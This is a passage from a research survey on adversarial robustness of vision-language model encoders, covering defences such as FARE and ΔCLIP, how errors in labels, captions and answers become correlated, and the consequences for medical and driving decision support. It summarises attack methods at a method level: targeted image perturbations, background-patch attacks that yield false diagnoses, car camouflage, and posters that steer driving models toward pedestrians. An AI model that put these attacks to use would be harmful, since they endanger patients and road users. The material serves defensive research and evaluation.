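In the experiments described so far, researchers alter images and record which outputs go wrong. They can also replace the encoder and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If altered images then cause fewer errors in labels, captions and answers alike, the encoder was a common source of those errors. This is a causal test because only the encoder differs between the two measurements.

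### FARE: a new encoder in an unchanged model

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made this test possible with FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). FARE is a form of adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training on perturbed images. Let $f_0$ be CLIP's original encoder and f the copy that training adjusts. For each photograph x, the procedure searches for the perturbed version z whose new vector lies farthest from the original vector of x, then changes f to bring the two closer. The loss is

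$$L(f, x) = \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(z) - f_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The search range includes x itself, so a small loss also keeps the vector of the clean photograph near its old position. An existing connector and language model can then work with the new encoder without retraining. FARE needs no labels, and its two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP.

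Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small movements of the image vector have a limited effect on zero-shot labels. If the vector moves by 1 per cent of its length, its cosine with any text changes by at most 0.02. In the earlier example, the dog prompt led the cat prompt by 0.05, so it would still lead by at least 0.01. This holds whether fine-tuning or a perturbation moves the vector, but there is no comparable guarantee for captions and answers.

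The team put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked the model on each task using gradients computed through the whole model, which is a harsher test than attacking the encoder alone. Training and attacks in this table both used a budget of 4/255. Caption scores are CIDEr values, and the other scores are percentages.

| Task | CLIP, clean | CLIP, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
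| Zero-shot labels, average of 13 datasets | 73.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 3.1 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 1.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| VQAv2 answers | 74.5 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| TextVQA answers | 37.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

The attacks reduced every score to almost nothing with the original encoder. With FARE, the score on each task under attack was between 29 and 44 per cent of what ordinary CLIP had reached on clean images. Scores under attack also rose for OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, from 1.1 to 22.8 on COCO captions and from 0.0 to 21.0 on VQAv2.

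The sensitivity of CLIP's encoder was therefore a cause of the errors in all three tasks. The tasks may still have failed on different images, because each had its own perturbations. FARE also shrinks displacements in every direction, so it would protect two tasks even if they depended on perpendicular directions and no single displacement harmed both. In the two-entry example, halving every displacement makes both the class and the colour answer less likely to fail, although either can still fail without the other.

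Schlarmann and colleagues also kept the altered images fixed and changed only the encoder. COCO images optimised on OpenFlamingo lowered the caption score of the original LLaVA-1.5 to 25.5. With the FARE encoder, the same images scored 108.8. For images optimised on LLaVA-1.5 itself, the score rose from 3.1 to 105.3. So the damage had come through the original encoder, and the language model could describe the pictures well once it received better vectors. The test is weaker evidence of FARE's robustness, since a perturbation made for one encoder often fails on another.

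### Protection learned from labels alone

An older method, TeCoA (2023), allows a more selective test. It trains CLIP's encoder to give perturbed ImageNet photographs the right zero-shot label, and its loss does not penalize shifts in the embedding that leave those labels unchanged. If captions and answers depended on entirely different directions in the embedding space than the labels do, this training should have done little to help them.

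Training the encoder to resist attacks on its ImageNet labels protected LLaVA-1.5's captions and answers almost as much as FARE did. Under attacks of size 4/255, the score rose from 3.1 to 35.3 on COCO captions and from 0.0 to 31.7 on VQAv2, where FARE scored slightly lower, at 30.5. The training used no captions or questions, so the protection spread from labels to other tasks. Damage spread the same way when a logo optimised to change CLIP's labels also lowered caption and answer scores. However, training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes may make the encoder less sensitive in general, including in directions that hardly affect labels.

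FARE's results point to the same shared layers. The paper defines its loss on the vector that CLIP compares with texts, but LLaVA's language model receives patch vectors. Captions still benefited from the training, so it must have changed layers that produce both kinds of vector. The class-token attack in *VEAttack* also did most of its damage in those layers.

### Encoders trained on perturbed images from the start

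FARE adds a short period of robust training to a finished encoder. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes ΔCLIP, an encoder trained throughout on perturbed images from a web-scale collection of image-text pairs. The table gives that paper's scores on clean images and under attack at 4/255. The encoders produce the labels directly, while versions of LLaVA produce the captions and answers.

| Task | CLIP | FARE | ΔCLIP |
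|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 76.6 → 0.0 | 70.8 → 35.4 | 74.8 → 60.0 |
| COCO captions | 121.7 → 4.4 | 106.8 → 52.8 | 120.1 → 100.1 |
| VQAv2 answers | 71.5 → 0.3 | 66.4 → 30.5 | 74.8 → 59.6 |
| TextVQA answers | 37.0 → 0.0 | 26.2 → 10.2 | 42.7 → 29.8 |

ΔCLIP improved scores on every task under attack, with little or no loss on clean images. This comparison is a weaker causal test than FARE's because ΔCLIP is a larger network with different training data, and the language model learned to work with it. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain.

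In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA's connector and language model around each of two large encoders that other researchers had made robust by training them to classify perturbed images. With the larger encoder, ViT-G, the model scored 76.6 on COCO captions and 49.3 on VQAv2 under attack at 4/255, compared with 35.1 and 28.9 for FARE.

The language model can add some protection, but apparently only if the encoder is already robust. *Double Visual Defense* adds a second stage that trains the language model to answer correctly about perturbed images. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, this raised ΔCLIP's scores under attack from 41.1 to 52.4 on VQAv2 and from 76.4 to 81.3 on COCO captions. The second stage also adjusts the encoder slightly, so the gains may not come entirely from the language model. Using this stage with ordinary CLIP produced a model that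 no longer worked. That fits the bottleneck argument, although training can also collapse for other reasons.

### Costs on clean and damaged images

Replacing CLIP with FARE lowered every clean score in the first table, by 8 per cent on VQAv2 and by 26 per cent on TextVQA. The average F1 score on POPE, which combines how many present objects the model recognises with how rarely it reports absent ones, fell from 84.5 to 76.3. All the tasks got worse after this one replacement, which is further evidence that they depend on the same encoder.

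The losses were much larger on images unlike those in the fine-tuning data. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, label accuracy fell from 62.6 to 18.3 per cent. On ImageNet-A, which contains ordinary photographs that image classifiers often mislabel, *Double Visual Defense* reports that accuracy fell from 70.8 to 23.7 per cent with FARE, while ΔCLIP reached 46.1 per cent. The paper attributes FARE's losses to overfitting on ImageNet, whose images are less varied than CLIP's original training images.

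Robustness to attacks also doesn't imply robustness to bad weather. Malik and colleagues damaged COCO photographs at five levels of severity and measured how much of its caption score each model lost between the mildest and worst levels.

| Image damage | CLIP | FARE | Malik and colleagues' ViT-G model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 56.7% |
| Motion blur | 21.6% | 61.4% | 39.6% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
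| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 2.2% |

FARE's training changes each pixel value by only a small amount. JPEG compression causes roughly similar changes, but fog and low contrast shift whole regions of the picture by much more. An operator who installed FARE to guard against attacks could therefore get worse captions for images taken in fog.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found the same weakness with misleading words. On 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong name attached, their group of FARE and TeCoA encoders labelled 31.6 per cent correctly, fewer than the group of ordinary CLIP encoders did. The encoders in the two groups aren't matched, so differences in size or design may explain some of the gap. The researchers conclude that the gains of hardened encoders don't carry over from one kind of adversarial image to another, or from one task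 to another. Their conclusion about tasks doesn't contradict the results for small pixel changes, where labels, captions and answers all improved.

### Larger budgets and stronger attacks

The protection depends on the attack budget used in training. FARE trained at 2/255 scored higher on clean COCO images than FARE trained at 4/255 (109.9 against 102.4), but lower when the attack used 4/255 (31.0 against 40.9). When Malik and colleagues raised the attack budget to 8/255, the score of the version trained at 4/255 fell to 18.0 on COCO captions and 22.0 on VQAv2.

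The limit is clearer in targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with ordinary CLIP and none succeeded with FARE trained at that budget. Their abstract claims that such attacks by third parties "are no longer possible". At 8/255, Malik and colleagues succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts against the same kind of model. At 16/255, *Double Visual Defense* reports success rates of 20, 40, 80 and 90 per cent for four different sentences. The abstract's claim therefore holds at 4/255 but not for larger changes, which people are also more likely to notice.

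Later measurements have mostly confirmed FARE's gains at 4/255. On COCO captions, the original paper reports a score under attack of 40.9, Malik and colleagues report 35.1, and *Double Visual Defense* reports 52.8. On VQAv2, all three figures lie between 28.9 and 30.5. Each team drew its own sample of 500 images, which may explain some of the spread. All three used the same general procedure, so their agreement does not guarantee that the gains would hold against a different kind of attack.

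Even within this procedure, a defence tested only against a weak attack may look far better than it is. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, FARE scored 61.1 on COCO captions after one 100-step attack at reduced numerical precision. Its score fell to 35.1 when they used several correct captions in turn and repeated the attack at higher precision on the images that had resisted. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps for their targeted attacks because 500 steps succeeded much less often.

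### A robust text encoder

Small changes to a text can also displace its vector. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes LEAF, a method that applies FARE's idea to text. LEAF trains the text encoder so that the vector of a sentence with one altered character stays near the vector that the original encoder produced for the correct sentence.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested all four combinations of ordinary and robust image and text encoders. The table lists the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 under each attack. The image attack changes ImageNet photographs by up to 2/255, and the text attack changes one character in a news text that CLIP must classify by topic.

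| Image encoder | Text encoder | Image attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 46.0% | 63.2% |

Making either the text encoder or the image encoder robust gave no protection against altered inputs to the other. So each encoder has its own weakness, although both place their vectors in one space. The image encoder is the one that matters for linked errors in labels, captions and answers, and LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder.

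A robust text encoder helps when people search for images with misspelled queries. Ordinary CLIP ranked the right COCO photograph first for 49.1 per cent of clean queries and 30.7 per cent of queries with two altered characters. With both encoders robust, the figures were 48.7 and 40.2 per cent, but accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 76.4 to 72.6 per cent. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that change the image and the text together, so such attacks might still succeed.

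### Correcting the image at test time

Other defences leave the weights alone and correct each image when it arrives. Test-time counterattack (TTC), published in 2025, adds a second perturbation that moves the image's vector as far as possible from where it is:

$$\delta = \underset{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2$$

TTC moves the vector away from its current position in the hope that an attack pushed it to a bad place and that the move will bring it back to a better one. TTC does not determine where the clean vector was.

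Kim and Um extend this method in MAC. It makes a second, slightly altered view of the image, counterattacks both views and averages the resulting class scores. It sets the strength of each counterattack by measuring how far the view's vector moves, relative to the vector's length, under mild random changes such as blur and rotation. This works because attacked images are less stable than clean ones. With the chosen settings, the strength rises smoothly but steeply with this measure, from below 1 per cent at 0.65 to above 99 per cent at 0.75.

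Averaged over ten classification datasets, an attack at 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy from 58.9 per cent to 0. TTC raised accuracy under attack to 6.8 per cent and MAC raised it to 45.2. Unlike FARE, both did so with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which was 58.7 per cent with MAC. But the attacker had optimised the images on CLIP without either defence. When Kim and Um computed the attack through MAC itself, MAC's accuracy fell to 17.5 per cent, and TTC's was 2.4 per cent on the same images. MAC's 45.2 per cent therefore can't be compared with FARE's scores, which come from attacks computed through the hardened encoder.

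All 20 datasets in the paper test classification, but MAC's corrected views are ordinary images, so they could also be given to a captioner. If one correction restored labels, captions and answers together, that would be stronger evidence of a common displacement than FARE provides, because it would concern a single perturbation of a single image.

### Moving one concept inside the model

FARE reduces displacements of every kind, whereas Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) impose one chosen displacement in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They changed the visual vectors in three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, just before the language model receives them, and kept the image, the question and the weights the same. VEV-UAP can displace these vectors only by changing the pixels.

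The method needs a concept vector, a direction that stands for something like "red". To find it, Savietto and colleagues average the visual vectors of many synthetic images that contain a red shape, subtract the average over all concepts, and scale the result to length 1. To turn concept A into concept B, they replace every visual vector h with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\, v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\, v_B$$

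If h has a component of 3 along "red", the change removes it and adds 3 along "blue". A patch that contains no red hardly changes.

The team made 300 swaps across 60 real photographs and asked for the colour of the main object. Qwen2.5-VL gave the inserted colour in 84.7 per cent of cases, InternVL2.5 in 88.4 and Gemma 3 in 95.7. In a harder test with synthetic scenes, the team tried to replace one coloured shape, such as a red square, with another, such as a blue triangle. The test counted a swap as successful if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and left a third object unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 78.1 per cent of cases, InternVL2.5 in 35.9 and Gemma 3 in 75.3.

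The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-VL to describe a photograph of a red rose. After the change from red to blue, it described a blue rose on a white woven background, and the rest of the description matched the scene. The same kind of displacement can therefore cause the same error in a description and in an answer about colour. But the description is a single printed example, and the success rates for colours and objects come from different images, so neither shows how often several outputs about one image change together.

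A linear classifier can detect a concept in the vectors without identifying what the model uses. When Savietto and colleagues took the direction from a classifier trained to detect the colour, the swap worked in only 3.7 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and in 61.1 per cent for InternVL2.5. The probes on LLaVA's encoder may likewise detect concepts without showing what the model uses.

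Concept vectors also help explain errors that occur without any intervention. In scenes with up to 40 coloured shapes, all three models did worse at finding a particular shape when another shape had a concept vector close to the target's. Depending on the scene, they missed shapes that were present or reported shapes that were absent. The correlations between this closeness and accuracy are strong, from −0.69 to −0.97, but they are based on averages over groups of trials, and the relation would be weaker for single trials.

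### Two encoders in one model

If a single encoder is a common source of errors, adding a second might help. In a model with several encoders, a fusion step combines their outputs, for instance by placing the vectors side by side, and passes the result to the language model. Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA with two encoders, each with its own connector, and attacked them at 4/255 with the shorter, 100-step attack. ViT-G and ViT-H are the two robust encoders from their other experiments.

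| Encoders | COCO captions, clean → attacked | TextVQA answers, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 → 12.4 | 44.1 → 8.7 |
| FARE | 117.9 → 61.1 | 32.7 → 14.5 |
| ViT-G | 110.4 → 93.2 | 24.3 → 16.0 |
| ViT-G and CLIP | 125.9 → 18.1 | 46.2 → 9.0 |
| ViT-G and FARE | 116.8 → 64.8 | 33.3 → 15.5 |
| ViT-G and ViT-H | 108.9 → 94.4 | 24.6 → 19.2 |

With ViT-G and CLIP together, the model was almost as fragile as with CLIP alone, for both captions and answers. Malik and colleagues conclude that a model with several encoders is only as robust as its weakest encoder. The clean scores were also close to those of CLIP alone, so the language model had probably learned to rely mostly on CLIP's vectors, and an attacker could attack it through them.

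Adding a second encoder can increase errors. Suppose each of two encoders is distorted on 20 per cent of images, independently of the other. Both are then distorted on only 4 per cent of images, but at least one is distorted on 36 per cent. A model that fails whenever either set of vectors is distorted will therefore fail on 36 per cent of images, compared with 20 per cent for a model with one encoder. The second encoder helps only if the model can identify and use the undistorted vectors, and ordinary training on clean images does little to develop that ability.

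Two encoders may not be distorted independently. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) calls an encoder redundant if removing it does not harm performance, or even improves it. This can happen when the encoders have learned overlapping features. If accuracy falls after an encoder is removed, that encoder contributes something, but it may still fail on the same images as the others. An encoder that adds nothing on clean images could still be a useful backup if it remained accurate where the other fails.

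To tell whether a second encoder compensates for the first one's errors or repeats them, researchers would need to record whether a readout from each encoder alone is wrong for each altered image, then count how often both are wrong. Malik and colleagues report average scores, which don't contain this information. Attacks optimised on several CLIP encoders at once also spoiled most captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a different developer or architecture doesn't prove that a model's errors are independent.

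## What linked errors mean for decision support

Suppose a clinician opens a chest X-ray in a program that runs on a VLM. The program labels the image "pneumonia", captions it with a description of a shadow in the right lung that fits pneumonia, and answers "pneumonia" when asked for the most likely diagnosis. All three outputs come from one model, and perhaps from one set of visual vectors, so they may not be independent opinions. Their value as a cross-check depends on how often they are wrong together.

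In an invented example with only two outputs, the caption and the answer, each is wrong on 10 per cent of images. Both are wrong on 1 per cent of images if the errors are independent, but on 5.5 per cent if φ, the correlation between the two failures, is 0.5. With that correlation, the second output offers far less protection than the clinician might assume.

The clinician can't see whether the outputs are right, only whether they agree. If the caption wrongly suggests pneumonia and the answer wrongly suggests a collapsed lung, the conflict is a warning. So a hidden error requires the same wrong content in both outputs as well as a joint failure. Let p be the failure rate of each output, $p_{12}$ the joint failure rate, and s the share of joint failures with the same wrong content. If correct outputs always agree with each other, the chance that an agreed finding is wrong is

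$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{s\,p_{12}}{1 - 2p + p_{12} + s\,p_{12}}$$

| | Same wrong content in 10% of joint failures | Same wrong content in 90% of joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| φ = 0.5 | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Agreement is still good evidence when failures coincide but their contents rarely match, and much weaker evidence when their contents often match too. In theQuery latter case, the outputs also conflict less often, on about 10 per cent of images compared with 19 per cent in the most favourable case. Users would see fewer contradictions and might trust the program more, even though many more errors go undetected.

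Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event disables several components that are supposed to back each other up. Two cooling pumps on the same power supply are an example. A simple model, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to shared causes, which gives a joint rate of roughly

$$\beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

With p = 10 per cent and β = 0.5, the probability that both pumps fail is 5.25 per cent, nearly all of it from shared causes. A third pump on the same power supply would not reduce the risk from those causes. In a VLM, the equivalent of the power supply may be the encoder, but it may also be the language model, the training data or the image file.

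### Medical images

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs on medical images with 40 kinds of damage. These included ordinary blur and noise, as well as faults specific to certain types of scanner, such as metal streaks in CT and ghosting in MRI. The models answered questions, wrote captions and located structures in the images.

Image damage affected the three tasks very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0 per cent of the questions correctly on clean images, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points on damaged ones. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, lost only 3.1 points on questions, but its accuracy in locating structures fell from 65.4 to 22.3 per cent. Caption scores hardly changed for any model, with losses below 0.02 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption.

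BLEU is a poor measure of clinical errors. "There is no pleural effusion on the left" and "There is a pleural effusion on the left" share seven of their eight words but have opposite meanings. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions rely on high-level cues that low-level damage leaves intact, but BLEU can't distinguish this from captions in which only a decisive word changes. A developer who relied on BLEU could conclude that captions are a stable check on the answers without knowing whether the findings in the captions are correct.

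The results also don't show whether the tasks fail together, because each task used a different image collection. In addition, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned attention layers in the vision encoder for the locating task, so that task no longer used the same encoder weights as the other two.

An attacker can do harm without altering the diagnostic region of an image. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) outline that region with a segmentation model, then change only patches in the background, by up to 16/255. They optimise these changes on four CLIP encoders, with an additional loss term that shifts the model's attention away from the diagnostic region and towards the altered patches.

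A judge model scored how far the target model's output departed from the true findings while staying clinically plausible. The attack scored 0.79 against InternVL, 0.68 against a medical model called BioMedLlama-Vision and about 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the attention term, the score against Gemini fell to 0.27. The experiment shows that false findings can transfer between models, including closed ones. Ghosh and colleagues evaluated only one diagnostic text per image, so they did not test whether labels, captions and answers would repeat the same false findings. Their method suggests why a clinician who inspects the lesion might find nothing suspicious in the image. An independent human reading is still valuable because the method leaves the evidence for the right diagnosis in the image.

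### A driving model's explanation and its path

The closest test of whether two outputs change together under ordinary damage comes from driving. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and produces a 64-point path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short explanation, such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, clean and with eight kinds of damage, and recorded whether each output changed.

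The explanation counted as changed if even one word differed, and the path counted as changed if it moved more than 5 m on a measure that covers all 64 points. The joint rates and φ in the table follow from the published change rates and alarm statistics.

| Damage | Explanation changed | Path changed | Both if independent | Both, observed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 3.1% | 13.8% | 0.75 |
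| Mild noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 3.4% | 14.8% | 0.76 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 16.0% | 28.4% | 0.53 |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 20.2% | 32.8% | 0.52 |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 37.2% | 44.7% | 0.33 |

In light fog, both outputs changed together more than four times as often as they would have if the changes were independent. The changes are linked in every row. Because each row covers one setting, mixing mild and severe damage can't explain the link, but differences in difficulty between scenes could partly explain it.

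An output can change without becoming wrong. Under severe noise, 71 per cent of the paths changed, but the average distance between the predicted and the true path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 m. The 5 m threshold applies to the norm of all 64 displacements together, so it corresponds to about 0.6 m per point. This doesn't support Priyadershi and Frtunikj's statement that such a deviation is enough to leave several lanes at motorway speed.

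The link has at least two possible explanations. The outputs may share damaged visual vectors, or the path may depend on the text of the explanation. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj suppressed the explanation, the average path error rose in all nine conditions, including clean images, which suggests that the text plays some role. They treat the link as a correlation and do not claim that one output controls the other.

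They also tested whether a changed explanation could serve as a warning that the path had changed. In mild noise, it caught 79 per cent of the changed paths, with false alarms in 4 per cent of the scenes where the path stayed the same. In severe noise, it caught 63 per cent, with false alarms in 27 per cent. In the missed cases, the explanation was exactly the same as before. The researchers suspect that the language part defaults to common phrases when the visual evidence is weak, while the part that computes the path has no such default. The explanations also sounded equally certain on clean and damaged images, so a passenger who reads "the lane ahead is clear" learns little about whether the camera can still see the lane.

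In a real car, this alarm would need a substitute for the clean image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations across successive frames but have not tested this idea.

### Perception, prediction and planning

Other driving tests score several outputs without counting how often they fail together. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, optimised a texture that covers a whole car in the CARLA driving simulator to attack Dolphins, a VLM for driving. The texture pushes the outputs of the model's encoder and connector away from their normal values. The attack succeeded in 78 per cent of planning tests, 56 per cent of prediction tests and 28 per cent of perception tests, while a random texture never succeeded.

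If the three rates refer to the same images, all three outputs could fail together on between 0 and 28 per cent of them, or on 12 per cent if the failures were independent. More important for a human supervisor, the plan would be wrong on at least half of the images without a successful attack on perception. A correct description of the scene would then be weak evidence that the plan is correct.

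Kong and colleagues also had language models grade the texts out of 10. With a random texture, general descriptions scored 8.2, descriptions of regions 8.5 and driving suggestions 7.9. With the optimised texture, the scores were 4.3, 4.5 and 4.1. The scores fell by similar amounts on all three tasks, although the success rates differed nearly threefold. The scoring method can therefore affect whether a shared distortion seems to harm all tasks equally. The attack requires the target model's weights, so the results show what an attacker with that access could do.

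In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) targeted the whole chain of reasoning without access to the model's weights. They report an average improvement of 13.43 per cent over earlier attacks. This average doesn't give the share of scenes in which every step went wrong.

A model's driving outputs can also agree when it makes little use of the image. DriveBench, introduced in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025), tests perception, prediction, planning and explanation with clean, damaged and missing images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6 per cent of one set of behaviour questions. A model that always gives this answer scores well on them without any image. If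 it also describes an open road and plans to continue, its outputs agree because they reflect the same default, which a more robust encoder would not remove.

*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition that uses DriveBench, lists "multi-task consistency" as one of its challenges. But its published baseline consists of separate scores, such as 75.5 for multiple-choice perception questions and 59.2 for multiple-choice prediction questions.

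These medical and driving results come from stored images, recorded drives and simulators. They include no field incident in which one distorted image caused errors in several outputs, and they give no estimate of how often this happens in practice.

### Instructions written into the image

Legible text in an image can also mislead a model. If someone writes "no abnormality, recommend discharge" in the corner of an X-ray, the encoder correctly passes the words on, and the error arises when the language model treats them as evidence or as a command. An error caused by a perturbation begins in the visual vectors.

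A distorted representation may affect every task that uses the damaged vectors, whereas written words affect the requests they are relevant to, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test with an instruction to answer "no". An instruction that mentions the whole report could change several outputs at once, and the errors would agree with each other because the attacker dictated them.

The defences differ as well. Text recognition can find a written instruction, but a hospital can't delete all writing from its images, because X-rays are marked with the patient's name and the side of the body. Adversarial fine-tuning is unlikely to help against legible words, since encoders hardened this way did worse than ordinary ones in the test by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues.

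The image encoder does not process instructions in the user's prompt. *VSF-Med* (2025) contains about 3,000 prompt-based cases for medical VLMs, built from 200 prompts taken from real radiology reports. For driving, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) separates sensor damage from prompt damage and finds that VLM-based systems cope with most sensor damage better than models without language do, but remain highly vulnerable to corrupted prompts. These results are evidence about how models handle instructions, not about linked errors through a shared image representation.

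The attack by Ghosh and colleagues lies between the two kinds. It starts from a white picture with the false diagnosis written on it, optimises this picture, and then makes the background patches of the medical image resemble it in CLIP's embedding space. The patches' vectors may therefore resemble those of a written diagnosis even though a person sees no writing, so text recognition would probably not detect the attack.

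### One border, several decisions

A driver-assistance system or a robot makes decisions continually, so its operator might rely on the next frame to expose an error in the last one. In *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single perturbation could defeat this check. They optimised a 6-pixel-wide border on a 300-by-300-pixel image to produce different chosen outputs for different scenes. The same border might make the model mistake a pedestrian for a plastic bag and a cycle-lane sign for a motor-lane sign.

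In the main test, the attack aimed at several ImageNet classes at once, and an attempt succeeded only if the model's reply matched the chosen word exactly. With five classes, the border succeeded on 63 per cent of new images for LLaVA-1.5, 66 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 80 per cent for InternVL3. With nine classes, the rates were 42, 31 and 48 per cent.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors. The border moves the vectors of all images into one distant region, where the content of each image shifts its vector slightly in a different direction. The optimisation searches for a place where these small shifts produce the words the attacker wants. The damaged vectors still contain some information about the scene, and the attacker uses it to select the error.

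The experiment used the same request, "Describe this image", with different images. It shows that one physical cause can produce different errors in the descriptions, so a check that looks for the same mistake in every frame would miss the shared cause. The experiment did not compare a label, a caption and an answer for one image.

The published rates don't establish that one perturbation hijacks a whole decision chain. In driving sequences with five kinds of scene, the attack's average success rate was 62 per cent per image. If the decisions failed independently, all five would go wrong in 9 per cent of sequences; if they always failed together, the share would be 62 per cent. Li and colleagues give averages for each sequence and don't report how often the attack succeeded on every decision in it. The test frames also closely resemble the training frames, because each group consists of ten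 similar frames from one video, five for training and five for testing. The attacker needs the model's weights, and the researchers leave use on a real camera to future work.

### What a check shares with the model it checks

Asking the same model again can change only the wording of the question and any randomness in the reply. This can expose an answer that was only slightly more probable than an alternative, but it helps little when the visual vectors clearly favour the wrong content, as in the ambiguous images of *Visual Semantic Entropy*.

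A second model with the same encoder but a different language model helps with errors that arise in the first language model. However, a distortion of the encoder affects both models, just as Kim and colleagues' single pattern affected both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. Before buying a second product as a check, a hospital would therefore need to ask both suppliers which encoder they use and whether they have changed its weights.

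A model with a different encoder shares less, but Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that this may not be enough. They optimised posters to make a driving model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier, and placed them on a bus shelter and a billboard in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how often each poster succeeded at the pedestrian crossing.

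| Poster optimised for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Suppose a car used the model the poster was made for, with a second model as a check. The rates imply that both would recommend the unsafe action in at least 34 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. If the two failed independently once the poster was in view, the figures would be 44 to 58 per cent. So the poster makes joint failure common even without further correlation between the models. Because the poster is designed to produce one particular action, the two models would also agree on the error.

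Fernandez and colleagues say that OmniDrive's EVA-CLIP encoder partly isolates it from the other two models. But posters made for other models succeeded on OmniDrive in 65 per cent of cases on average, about as often as on Dolphins (63 per cent) and LeapVAD (65 per cent). The attack still succeeded in 58 to 64 per cent of cases when the predictions of several models were combined.

These posters are large and visible, unlike the small perturbations that transferred poorly from a single CLIP encoder in the experiments with GDA. Fernandez and colleagues ran only five simulated approaches for each combination. They also didn't adjust their transfer rates for the unsafe recommendations that the models make without a poster. The results are a reason not to assume that different encoders fail independently, but they don't establish a transfer rate for real roads.

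Models also make the same errors without being attacked. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), three separately trained VLMs with different encoders gave the same confident wrong answers to some questions while making little use of the image. These examples were chosen to illustrate a failure that a new encoder can't fix, so they don't show how common it is.

In text-only tests, some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Llama model with vision and a related text-only model did so on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. But two models from different companies, with no publicly known relationship, agreed on 99.87 per cent of their joint errors. If errors on four-option questions were random, the figure would be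 33 per cent. Accurate models tended to agree on their errors more than weak ones, so the two best products are not necessarily the best pair to use together.

Linked errors also weaken voting among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had given the correct answer. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and erred independently, their vote would be right about 98 per cent of the time. These were legal questions without images, and VLMs may share errors to a different degree.

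### Regenerating the image and declining to answer

Another check uses an image generator to draw what the caption describes and an image encoder to compare the drawing with the original image. If the original shows a dog and the caption describes a boat, the two images should look different.

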